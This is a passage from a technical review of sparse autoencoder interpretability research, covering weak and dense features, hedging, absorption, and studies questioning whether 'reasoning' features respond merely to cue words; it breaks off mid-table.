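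The human judges were right 78% of the time on passages from the highest tenths of activation strength. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top tenth than in the bottom tenth, where it was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy was above 75% in the low tenths too.

Each tenth contains the same number of firings, so the average over all ten describes a typical firing. The test is therefore a better response to Robert_AIZI's objection than Anthropic's feature browser, where rare strong firings can fill most of the page.

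A simple model relates these accuracies to specificity. Suppose some share of a feature's firings fit a common theme, the rest look like any other text, and the judge always recognises the theme. If all four passages fit, the judge is always right. If three fit, two passages look out of place and the judge is right half the time. If two fit, the judge is right a third of the time. If fewer than two fit, no theme is visible and the judge can only guess.

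| Share of firings that fit the theme | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |

Under this model, an accuracy of 65% means a little under 80% of firings share a theme. Real judges make mistakes, so the true share could be higher. The volcano feature from the first section, with a specificity of 25%, would score barely better than chance.

But the weak firings do not have to share a theme with the strong ones. A feature that fires strongly on volcanoes and weakly on applause could pass in every tenth. Paulo and Belrose ran a second version of the test, in which the feature fires on all five passages but one comes from a different tenth. If the feature only detected whether a concept was present, passages from different tenths would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance. If it measured the degree of something, a strong passage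 among weak ones should be as easy to spot as a weak one among strong ones.

The results fit neither description. When four passages came from the highest tenth and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B, the judge in this version, found the low one 51% of the time. When the four came from a low tenth, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time. This is probably because strong activations share an obvious theme, so a weak one stands out, while weak activations have too little in common for a strong one to look odd.

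These results support a milder version of the Golden Gate pattern: weak activations are less coherent than strong ones but far from random. The results may understate the problem in other autoencoders, since Paulo and Belrose used TopK with only 32 active features per token. The Golden Gate autoencoder had no such limit, so it kept more weak activations.

### Concepts that stand out only at the top of their range

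Weak and unreliable activations also occur outside sparse autoencoders. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions that researchers usually derive from labelled examples. They took images and texts in which people had marked where a concept appears, then compared activations on the marked tokens with activations in samples without the concept.

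On a set of images labelled by surface and material, a threshold was set so that 98% of the tokens from samples without the concept fell below it. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens with the concept exceeded it on average. The rest were hard to tell from background noise. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "person" direction was fairly active on the dog, while many tokens showing the car barely activated the "car" direction.

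A small group of very high activations was much more reliable, and most images with a concept had at least one. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these activations SuperActivators. To detect a concept, they compared the highest activation in the sample with a threshold. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this gave an F1 of 0.83, against 0.69 for the next best method, asking the model whether the concept was present. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of activations on tokens with the concept.

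Part of this result comes from the detection rule. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, none of which contain the concept, and each has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one does is 98%, so the detector would flag nearly every such text. A rule that relies on the highest activation needs a very strict threshold, even if moderate activations carry useful information.

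Goldberg and colleagues also propose a cause in the model itself. Some attention heads are most sensitive to tokens with a strong concept signal and add more of the same signal. In an idealised head of this kind, the difference in activation between two tokens grows from one layer to the next:

new difference = (1 + λγV) × old difference

Here λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept, and V is an average of how much activations vary among the tokens the head attends to. All three are positive, so differences between tokens always grow. When a few tokens are already far above the others, the differences at the top grow fastest. A weak activation could therefore come from the model concentrating a concept in a few tokens, from a fault in the tool that measures it, or from both.

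Sparse autoencoder features were the one exception to the main finding. They detected concepts competitively, and did so about equally well whether the threshold admitted a small or a large fraction of the activations. The researchers think this is because autoencoder training already encourages sparsity. Their advice to rely only on the strongest activations therefore applies to other concept vectors, and their experiments give no reason to discard every weak activation of an autoencoder feature.

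### Averages that hide the most active features

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by the average score of a random sample of its features. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this can be misleading, because a feature that fires on half of all tokens counts no more than one that fires on one in a million. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it fires.

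The difference shows up in a hypothetical dictionary with 10,000 well-labeled features that rarely fire and 20 poorly labeled features that fire very often.

| | Rare features | Frequent features | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 10,000 | 20 | 10,020 |
| Share of tokens on which each fires | 0.2% | 40% | |
| Average number active on a token | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Interpretability score of each | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
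| Simple average score | | | 0.80 |
| Average weighted by frequency | | | 0.60 |

The frequent features make up 0.2% of the dictionary, and a random sample of 100 features has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Yet on a typical token, eight of the 28 active features mean little. The weighted average reflects the text a user is likely to examine better than the simple average, which describes the dictionary as a whole.

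The sparsity penalty in JumpReLU training does not prevent features that fire on many tokens. It penalizes L0, the sum of all the features' firing rates, so one feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that features that fired more often were less interpretable, at every level of sparsity they tried.

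They then added a penalty that rises with the square of a feature's firing rate. The penalty removed nearly all the very frequent features and tended to improve the weighted scores, though it made reconstruction slightly worse. But the researchers were unsure whether this was progress. The frequent features might represent something real that nobody had yet understood, and the penalty might break each one into several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret.

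### The Atomic Interpretable Unit study

Frequency ignores how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead rank features by dominance, the share of all feature activation on a token that comes from one feature:

dominance of feature i on x = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

Zhang and Wang's October 2026 study starts from the idea that features should serve as atomic interpretable units, which are basic units that an explanation credits directly without breaking them down further. This requires each concept to have one feature, each feature to have one concept, and the dictionary to cover all the concepts with no feature left unused. Few features should be active at once, so that a person can read the explanation. Zhang and Wang argue that if a dictionary breaks these rules in its most dominant features, explanations suffer more than an ordinary average suggests.

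The evaluation covered more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 features. For each feature, a language model wrote a label based on texts with high activation. Another model then had to use the label to rank three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high activation. Only a completely correct order counted, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

Zhang and Wang's ranking method checks a feature's label across the whole range of activation. They tested it on 80 synthetic features, comparing each correct label with a false one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. The ranking method identified the correct label for all 80 features. Methods based only on whether a feature fires identified it for at most 22, because both labels predict firing on the same inputs.

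The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the others. The dominant features did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders. The size of the gap depended on the design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 points |
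| ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 points |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 points |

The JumpReLU difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU autoencoders had too many active features for the effect to appear. They base this on their results with synthetic data, where they controlled sparsity directly and JumpReLU had the largest deficit.

The overall gap of 2.3 points is small, and the labels of dominant features still predicted activation far better than chance. The study is therefore weaker evidence that dominant features are harder to interpret than that they are no easier, but even the second finding counts against the assumption that the most active features are the best understood. The result does not depend entirely on language-model judges. In 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known concepts, the firings of dominant features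 were also less likely to stay within a single concept.

Dominant features were also more often near-duplicates. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times as many close matches in decoder direction as the average active feature. Two features with different labels can have much the same effect on the model. In one autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". In a sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount.

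### The case for dense features

Features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens are called dense. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these features represent signals the model needs most of the time. Rajamanoharan, who worked on the penalty against frequent features, also coauthored this paper.

Sun and colleagues took the dense features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions they spanned from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder did learn dense features. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have appeared in both cases. The experiment is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model, though it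 does not show what.

The researchers also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder feature cannot be negative, so it takes two to represent a quantity that can go either way. They identified roles for many of these features:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text.
- Some raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens with the same first letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
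- One pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it changes that uncertainty.
- Some follow the main topic of the current text, whatever the topic is.

Some frequent features score poorly because they represent position or affect the first letter of the next word, so the texts they fire on have little visible in common. Such a feature can have a clear function and still get a bad label.

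The features that follow a topic are harder to label. In one text, one feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the new text resembled more. The judge could not tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The researchers caution that the features might still represent a general property that is hard to describe. But if their meaning depends on context, no fixed label will fit them.

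### Hedging: a dictionary with too few features

Features can also fire weakly on the wrong text because training favours features that mix concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and describe how it happens when a dictionary has fewer features than the model has concepts. If two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a feature, that feature can reduce the reconstruction error by including some of the other concept.

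Suppose a model represents two concepts, "bridge" and "fog", as perpendicular directions of length 1. In the training text, 30% of tokens involve only a bridge, 10% involve both, and 60% involve neither. The proportions come from one of Chanin and colleagues' examples, but the names are invented. The autoencoder has no constant terms and a single feature, whose encoder and decoder use the same direction.

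A feature that points exactly along "bridge" reconstructs bridge tokens perfectly but misses the fog, which gives a squared error of 1 on the tokens with both. Now tilt the feature towards "fog" by an angle θ. The average error becomes:

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The left-hand term is the error added by describing plain bridges less accurately, and the right-hand term is the remaining error on tokens with both concepts. The total is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/3, which gives an angle of about 17 degrees. The best feature is therefore 0.96 × bridge + 0.29 × fog.

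| Token | Share of training text | Pure feature: activation | Pure feature: error | Mixed feature: activation | Mixed feature: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge only | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Bridge and fog | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Average error | | | 0.10 | | 0.07 |
| Fog only | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Training favors the mixed feature because its average error is 30% lower. Limiting how often features fire does not prevent this, since both versions fire on the same 40% of tokens. But the mixed feature also fires on text about fog with no bridge, at 0.29, about 30% of its usual strength on bridges. Its strongest firings are all on foggy bridges, so someone who read only the top examples would call it a bridge feature.

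In other toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that when two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one acquires a negative component of the other. When the concepts occur together only somewhat more often than chance, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent mixing, because a mixed feature would fire more often than a pure one.

To look for hedging in real models, the researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 features to each, and continued training. If the old features had absorbed parts of concepts that now had their own features, their directions should shift to remove those parts. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected from random directions. The remaining shift was largest in small dictionaries, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536 features. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to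 represent style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to style sheets.

A bigger dictionary reduces hedging but can make absorption worse, so size alone will not give every concept a clean feature.

### Too few active features

Even if a dictionary has a feature for every concept, its features can mix concepts when too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created synthetic activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each activation. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature became a mixture, because the five active features also had to account for part of the concepts left out. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed but many remained correct.

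The researchers then gave the correct dictionary the same limit of five active features. Its average reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing autoencoders, which is by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. If the L0 is too low, someone using this comparison would reject the dictionary that had found every concept.

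The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the decoder directions are, since features that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions. In the Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B layers they tested, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Features also worked best as classifiers around that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse. They acknowledge that the estimate is better at ruling out bad values than at finding an exact one, and that the same L0 may be too high for some features and too low for others.

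Interpretability scores are often better when L0 is low. Gao and colleagues found that simple word patterns described features better when fewer were active, and Smith and colleagues found that labels scored worse in most designs as L0 rose. Even so, a low L0 could yield features that are easy to describe from their firings but whose directions contain several concepts. A researcher who chose L0 by label scores alone might then get convincing labels for features that mix concepts.

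### Interference between overlapping directions

Features can also respond to each other's concepts because their directions overlap. Suppose a feature's encoder gives a score of 1 for each unit of its own concept and 0.2 for each unit of a related one, then subtracts 0.5. If the related concept has a strength of 2, the score is 0.4 − 0.5, which is negative, so the feature does not fire. If the strength is 4, the score is 0.8 − 0.5, and the feature fires at 0.3. Its own concept at the same strength would give 3.5. The feature therefore fires weakly on strong examples of a related concept, as the bridge feature may do on Alcatraz.

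Overlap is common in large dictionaries, but the angle between two directions is not enough to show how much it matters. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure what they call effective interference:

effective interference = overlap × frequency × magnitude

Overlap is the dot product of the two features' unit-length decoder directions. Frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and magnitude is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two features with an overlap of 0.6 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. Two features with an overlap of 0.1 that are active together on 20% of inputs, with an average product of 5, have an effective interference of 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1.

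Costa and Tolooshams tested several designs on Pythia-160M. Those that forced the encoder and decoder to use the same directions mainly reduced overlap between features that fired together. Designs with more freedom kept more of this overlap and compensated for it in other ways, such as by adjusting the constant the encoder adds to each score. Some overlap may be useful, since related concepts such as the days of the week can have related directions.

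For the same reason, similar decoder directions are only indirect evidence that features mix concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this similarity to estimate the right L0, which is one reason to check their estimate against how well the features classify labelled text, as they recommend.

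## Reasoning features that respond to words

A feature named after reasoning can be misnamed even when it is strongly active, whereas the name of a feature that mixes bridges with fog is wrong mainly when the feature is weakly active. Text that contains reasoning also contains typical words and phrases, and a feature may respond only to those. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that earlier methods would have linked to reasoning, and none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

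### How researchers pick out reasoning features

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. To find features involved in reasoning, researchers usually compare activations on text with and without it, and keep the features that differ most. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave two small models the same school maths problems with and without a request to think step by step. Copying a few features from the step-by-step run into the plain run raised the log-probability of the answer. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction and that an autoencoder can find it.

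Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words. They compared chains of thought by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the chains and suggested hesitation or rethinking. They then scored every feature of an autoencoder for a smaller DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters:

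ReasonScore = (share of activation near the words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's part of the average activation of all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, so a feature that responds to only one word scores low. The researchers read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. All the examples came from a collection of reasoning problems, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the features also fire on "wait" in other kinds of text, such as a notice to train passengers.

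Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by contrast alone. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from a general collection of web pages, books and papers, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. One reasoning dataset contained maths problems and the other questions on many subjects. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

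d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The main experiments used the top 100 features for each model, layer and dataset. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text fairly well.

A feature that only detects a word can rank above one that detects reasoning. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on texts containing "wait" and 0 on all others, and the word occurs in 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the rest. Its d is 1.05. Suppose another feature detects one real reasoning step, such as checking a result, without error. If that step occurs in 10% of the reasoning texts and in none of the others, the feature's d is only 0.47.

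The candidate features also depended heavily on the dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features on maths and the top 100 on general questions shared only 11 to 32. Different subjects may call for different kinds of reasoning, but a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

### Putting the words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay quiet on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. Their token-injection test checks the condition about phrases:

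1. Find the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, on average, in reasoning text.
2. Take 500 passages of ordinary text and add a few of these, for example three single tokens or two pairs. The eight ways of doing this include placing them at the start, scattering them through the text and replacing random words.
3. Compute Cohen's d again, this time between the altered and the unaltered passages, and classify the feature by its largest shift.

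The classes follow the usual conventions for large, medium and small effects. Averaged over the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset, the candidates divide as follows:

| Class | Shift in activation (d) | Significance | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 18% |
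| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | 26% |

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations across six models. They report that injection activated between 45% and 90% of candidates in the 14 main configurations. The range widens to between 43% and 96% with the other eight, which used other models or other ways of ranking features.

"Activated" overstates the smallest effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage had a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, against 50% with no effect. At a d of 0.8, the figure is 71%. Counting only large effects, the share of features activated is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the older Gemma 2 models. So the evidence that words alone drive these features is good for some models and weak for others.

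The results for absolute activations are also mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to their average of 558 on reasoning text. But their median activation rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

The test would be misleading for many other features. Adding the word "volcano" to a recipe should activate a volcano feature, because the text now mentions a volcano. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, so the result counts against a label such as "backtracking" but not against one such as "words that often introduce a correction". The researchers compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, not with passages containing random added words, so some of the shift in activation may come from disrupting the text. The specific words added are still the more likely cause of large shifts.

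### Counterexamples written by a language model

The main configurations left 364 context-dependent candidates. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 in each configuration, 248 in total, with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini received a feature's favourite tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and proposed what the feature might detect. In each round it then wrote five texts of each of two kinds:

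- Possible false positives: text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its highest value on the original reasoning texts.
- Possible false negatives: rewordings of the reasoning texts that keep their meaning. One counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value.

The search stopped once it had three valid examples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, and in 236 cases it was highly confident that the feature responded to something other than reasoning. Another 126 features from the remaining configurations also failed.

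Feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B is one of the clearest cases. It fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whatever comes next.

| Text | Reasoning? | Feature 4010 |
|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to" work out how many stamps Lily had, then subtract the one she lost | Yes | Fires |
| "First, I need to wipe the table", which is covered in crumbs | No | Fires |
| "First, I need to unlock the front door", with the key in my pocket | No | Fires |
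| Lily had 6 stamps and lost 1, so subtraction leaves 5 | Yes | Silent |
| Olivia had 7 marbles and found 2, which makes 9 | Yes | Silent |

The feature's activation was about 677 on both problem-solving and chores such as wiping the table. A researcher who looked only at maths problems might have named it "planning a solution".

Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One supposed false positive for feature 4510 is a story in which someone must hide from guards, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. This is planning, which many people would call reasoning. For feature 491, an original text works out where ethical problems could arise in AI development, starting with the training data. The rewording states only the conclusion, that ethical risks are greatest during data collection, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it.

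Finding counterexamples also doesn't measure how common they are. Ten rounds can produce 50 rewordings. A feature that fired on 90% of them would still have an 89% chance of failing on at least three, if the failures were independent. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 115 needed only one or two, and only three reached the limit of ten. The same 90% feature would have only a 7% chance of failing at least three times in two rounds. Most of these features must therefore have been easy to stop from firing, at least with rewordings that a model wrote for that purpose.

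### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might learn word cues instead of reasoning. They write the activation on reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies when people express the same reasoning in different words or a different order. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the k directions, all perpendicular to each other.

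The activations are those that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their sizes. In this setting, the penalty moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and removes any that started out smaller than that. The cue pays this cost once. The variation is divided among k − 1 features, so each carries only a little of it, and the penalty can remove nearly all of them. What matters is the size of the cut-off compared with the typical size of one of these small components:

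u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem puts an upper limit on how much of the variation survives, measured by squared size:

share recovered ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u

When a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue and the variation start out equally large. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives lower values than the limit.

| Directions the variation covers | u | Share of cue kept | Limit on share of variation kept | Exact share |
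|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 81% | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 3 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue keeps 90% of its strength, or 81% of its squared size, no matter how many directions the variation covers. A similar theorem applies to TopK autoencoders. If only ten features can be active and the variation covers 900 directions, those features can recover at most 19% of the variation on average.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, which is the point most in dispute. The cue survives because it has a fixed direction, not because it is a word. If a model represented backtracking along a fixed direction, the autoencoder would keep that just as easily. A real autoencoder also learns its directions, and could assign features to common patterns within the variation. Ma and colleagues call their mathematical model intentionally simplified and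 treat the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

### How much the tests rule out

The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is strict. A single feature must follow reasoning across every wording, and the selection favours features that are active in much of the reasoning text. A feature that responded both to "wait" and to an actual change of plan would fail, as would a set of features that represented backtracking only in combination. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast.

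Their passages were also short, at 64 tokens each. Galichin and colleagues report that their model wrote an average of about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A 64-token passage has little room for a failed attempt and a return to an earlier step, so it is a poor place to look for features that track either.

The choice of comparison text also matters. Chen and colleagues kept the maths problems the same and changed only the prompt, whereas Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with a general collection of text. The second comparison could also pick up features for mathematical vocabulary or for the style of a helpful assistant, so its candidates may have been worse than those of a more careful study.

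They used the same autoencoder as Galichin and colleagues but chose a new top 100 features for each dataset, and they did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had checked by hand. Injection affected 77% of the candidates from the maths data and 59% of those from the general questions. They examined 40 of the remaining candidates, and all 40 failed the counterexample test. These results make the 46 labels doubtful, especially because Galichin and colleagues used a list of words to select their features, but some of those features might still pass the same tests.

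### Word features that affect reasoning

A feature that responds to words could still be part of how a model reasons. Each token a language model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a model that writes "wait" may be more likely to go back and check its work. Ma and colleagues accept that steering a word feature can have this effect, but they argue that the checking then comes from abilities the model already had, which the feature need not represent.

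Galichin and colleagues steered their model by adding a feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. Six of the features they list improved results on all three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 53% to between 57% and 67%. With the best feature, the model solved 20 of the 30 problems instead of 16. That is a gain of only four problems, but longer thinking cannot explain it, because the feature made the chains of thought slightly shorter. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the score rose from 93.2% to at most 95.4%. The researchers had chosen most of these features for their results on MATH-500, so that gain may partly reflect luck.

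*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also uses words to find features. It selects features that raise the scores of keywords for a particular reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Steering with these features moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Features found through words can therefore help control reasoning, whatever else they represent.

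By contrast, Ma and colleagues found no improvement when they steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top candidate features. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but some of the drops were large. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering with one feature reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering clearly changed the output, but it may have been so strong that the model could no longer answer properly. The experiment used a different model and different features, so it does not contradict the earlier gains.

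Galichin and colleagues have another argument for their features, based on when the features appear. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, before its training in reasoning, and found no close match for any of the 46. After they continued the autoencoder's training on reasoning text, still on the base model, 4% had a match. When they then switched to the reasoning model, 60% did. Since the reasoning text contained the same words at both stages, the features must depend on something that changed in the model. That could be reasoning or the way the model represents words like "wait". The researchers concede that their measure, the angle between directions, may miss a feature whose direction has rotated.

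They do not appear to have replied directly to the criticism. But three of them, with a fourth researcher, found a similar problem in a different kind of model. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examines a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution so that another model can pick the best continuation. It helped ordinary maths models but failed to help reasoning models, and made some of them worse. The researchers found 50 features in the reward model that were more active on text from reasoning models. Forty responded to formatting, such as spaces and special characters, and only ten to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing. Selecting features by contrast had again picked out mostly surface differences, even though the researchers repeated the comparison across several models and datasets.

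Later work suggests that part of the problem comes from training autoencoders on one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained some autoencoders on single tokens and others on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In text with the cue words removed, the single-token autoencoders detected less than 5% of backtracking cases, while the best passage-level one detected 66%. The model's activations therefore carry information about backtracking beyond the usual words, but single-token features mostly miss it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses a related design that encodes a whole reasoning step together with the steps before it, so that its features can represent what the new step adds.

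## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

An autoencoder may miss a concept such as backtracking because it never learned a feature for it. But a feature it has learned can also fail to fire on text that plainly contains its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe features that fire on most examples of a concept but not on a few particular ones, where a more specific feature fires instead. They call this absorption.

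Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their concept because a computer program can check it without error, so they knew exactly where the concept occurred.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They recorded the residual stream at that last word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the first letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for the autoencoder feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

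The features in every autoencoder did worse than the probes. First-letter features had high specificity and low sensitivity in the sparsest autoencoders, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

Feature 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". The model can spell "short", and the probe classifies it correctly, so the activations do contain information about its first letter. Another feature, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens.

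Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time to find which one carries the first letter of "short". Each time, they measured the model's score for S minus its average score for the other letters. Removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. When they removed the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that feature 1085 supplies the letter as well as the word. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S".

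To measure how common this is, the researchers computed an absorption rate for each autoencoder:

1. Find the feature that best predicts a letter. Some letters have several, such as one for "L" and one for "l", so add further features as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much every active feature contributes to the model's answer. Count the word as absorbed if the top contributor has some similarity to the probe (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.
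4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40.

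The rate is probably too low, because step 2 leaves out words where the main feature fires weakly, and step 3 leaves out words where several features together represent the letter. The rate also can't cover the last third of the model, because after layer 17 attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changes at the word itself have little effect. However, the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at the data, and other thresholds would give other rates.

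First letters are also an odd concept to generalise from, since spelling has little to do with meaning. But Bussmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

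### Why training favours the silence

Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the model adds p to its activations whenever a word starts with S, and c whenever the word is "short". Since "short" starts with S, c never occurs without p. The activation vector is p for other S words and p + c for "short".

An autoencoder with two features can represent this in at least two ways:

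| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| General feature: encoder, decoder | p, p | p − c, p |
| Specific feature: encoder, decoder | c, c | √2 c, (p + c)/√2 |
| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short", divided by λ | 2 | 1.41 |

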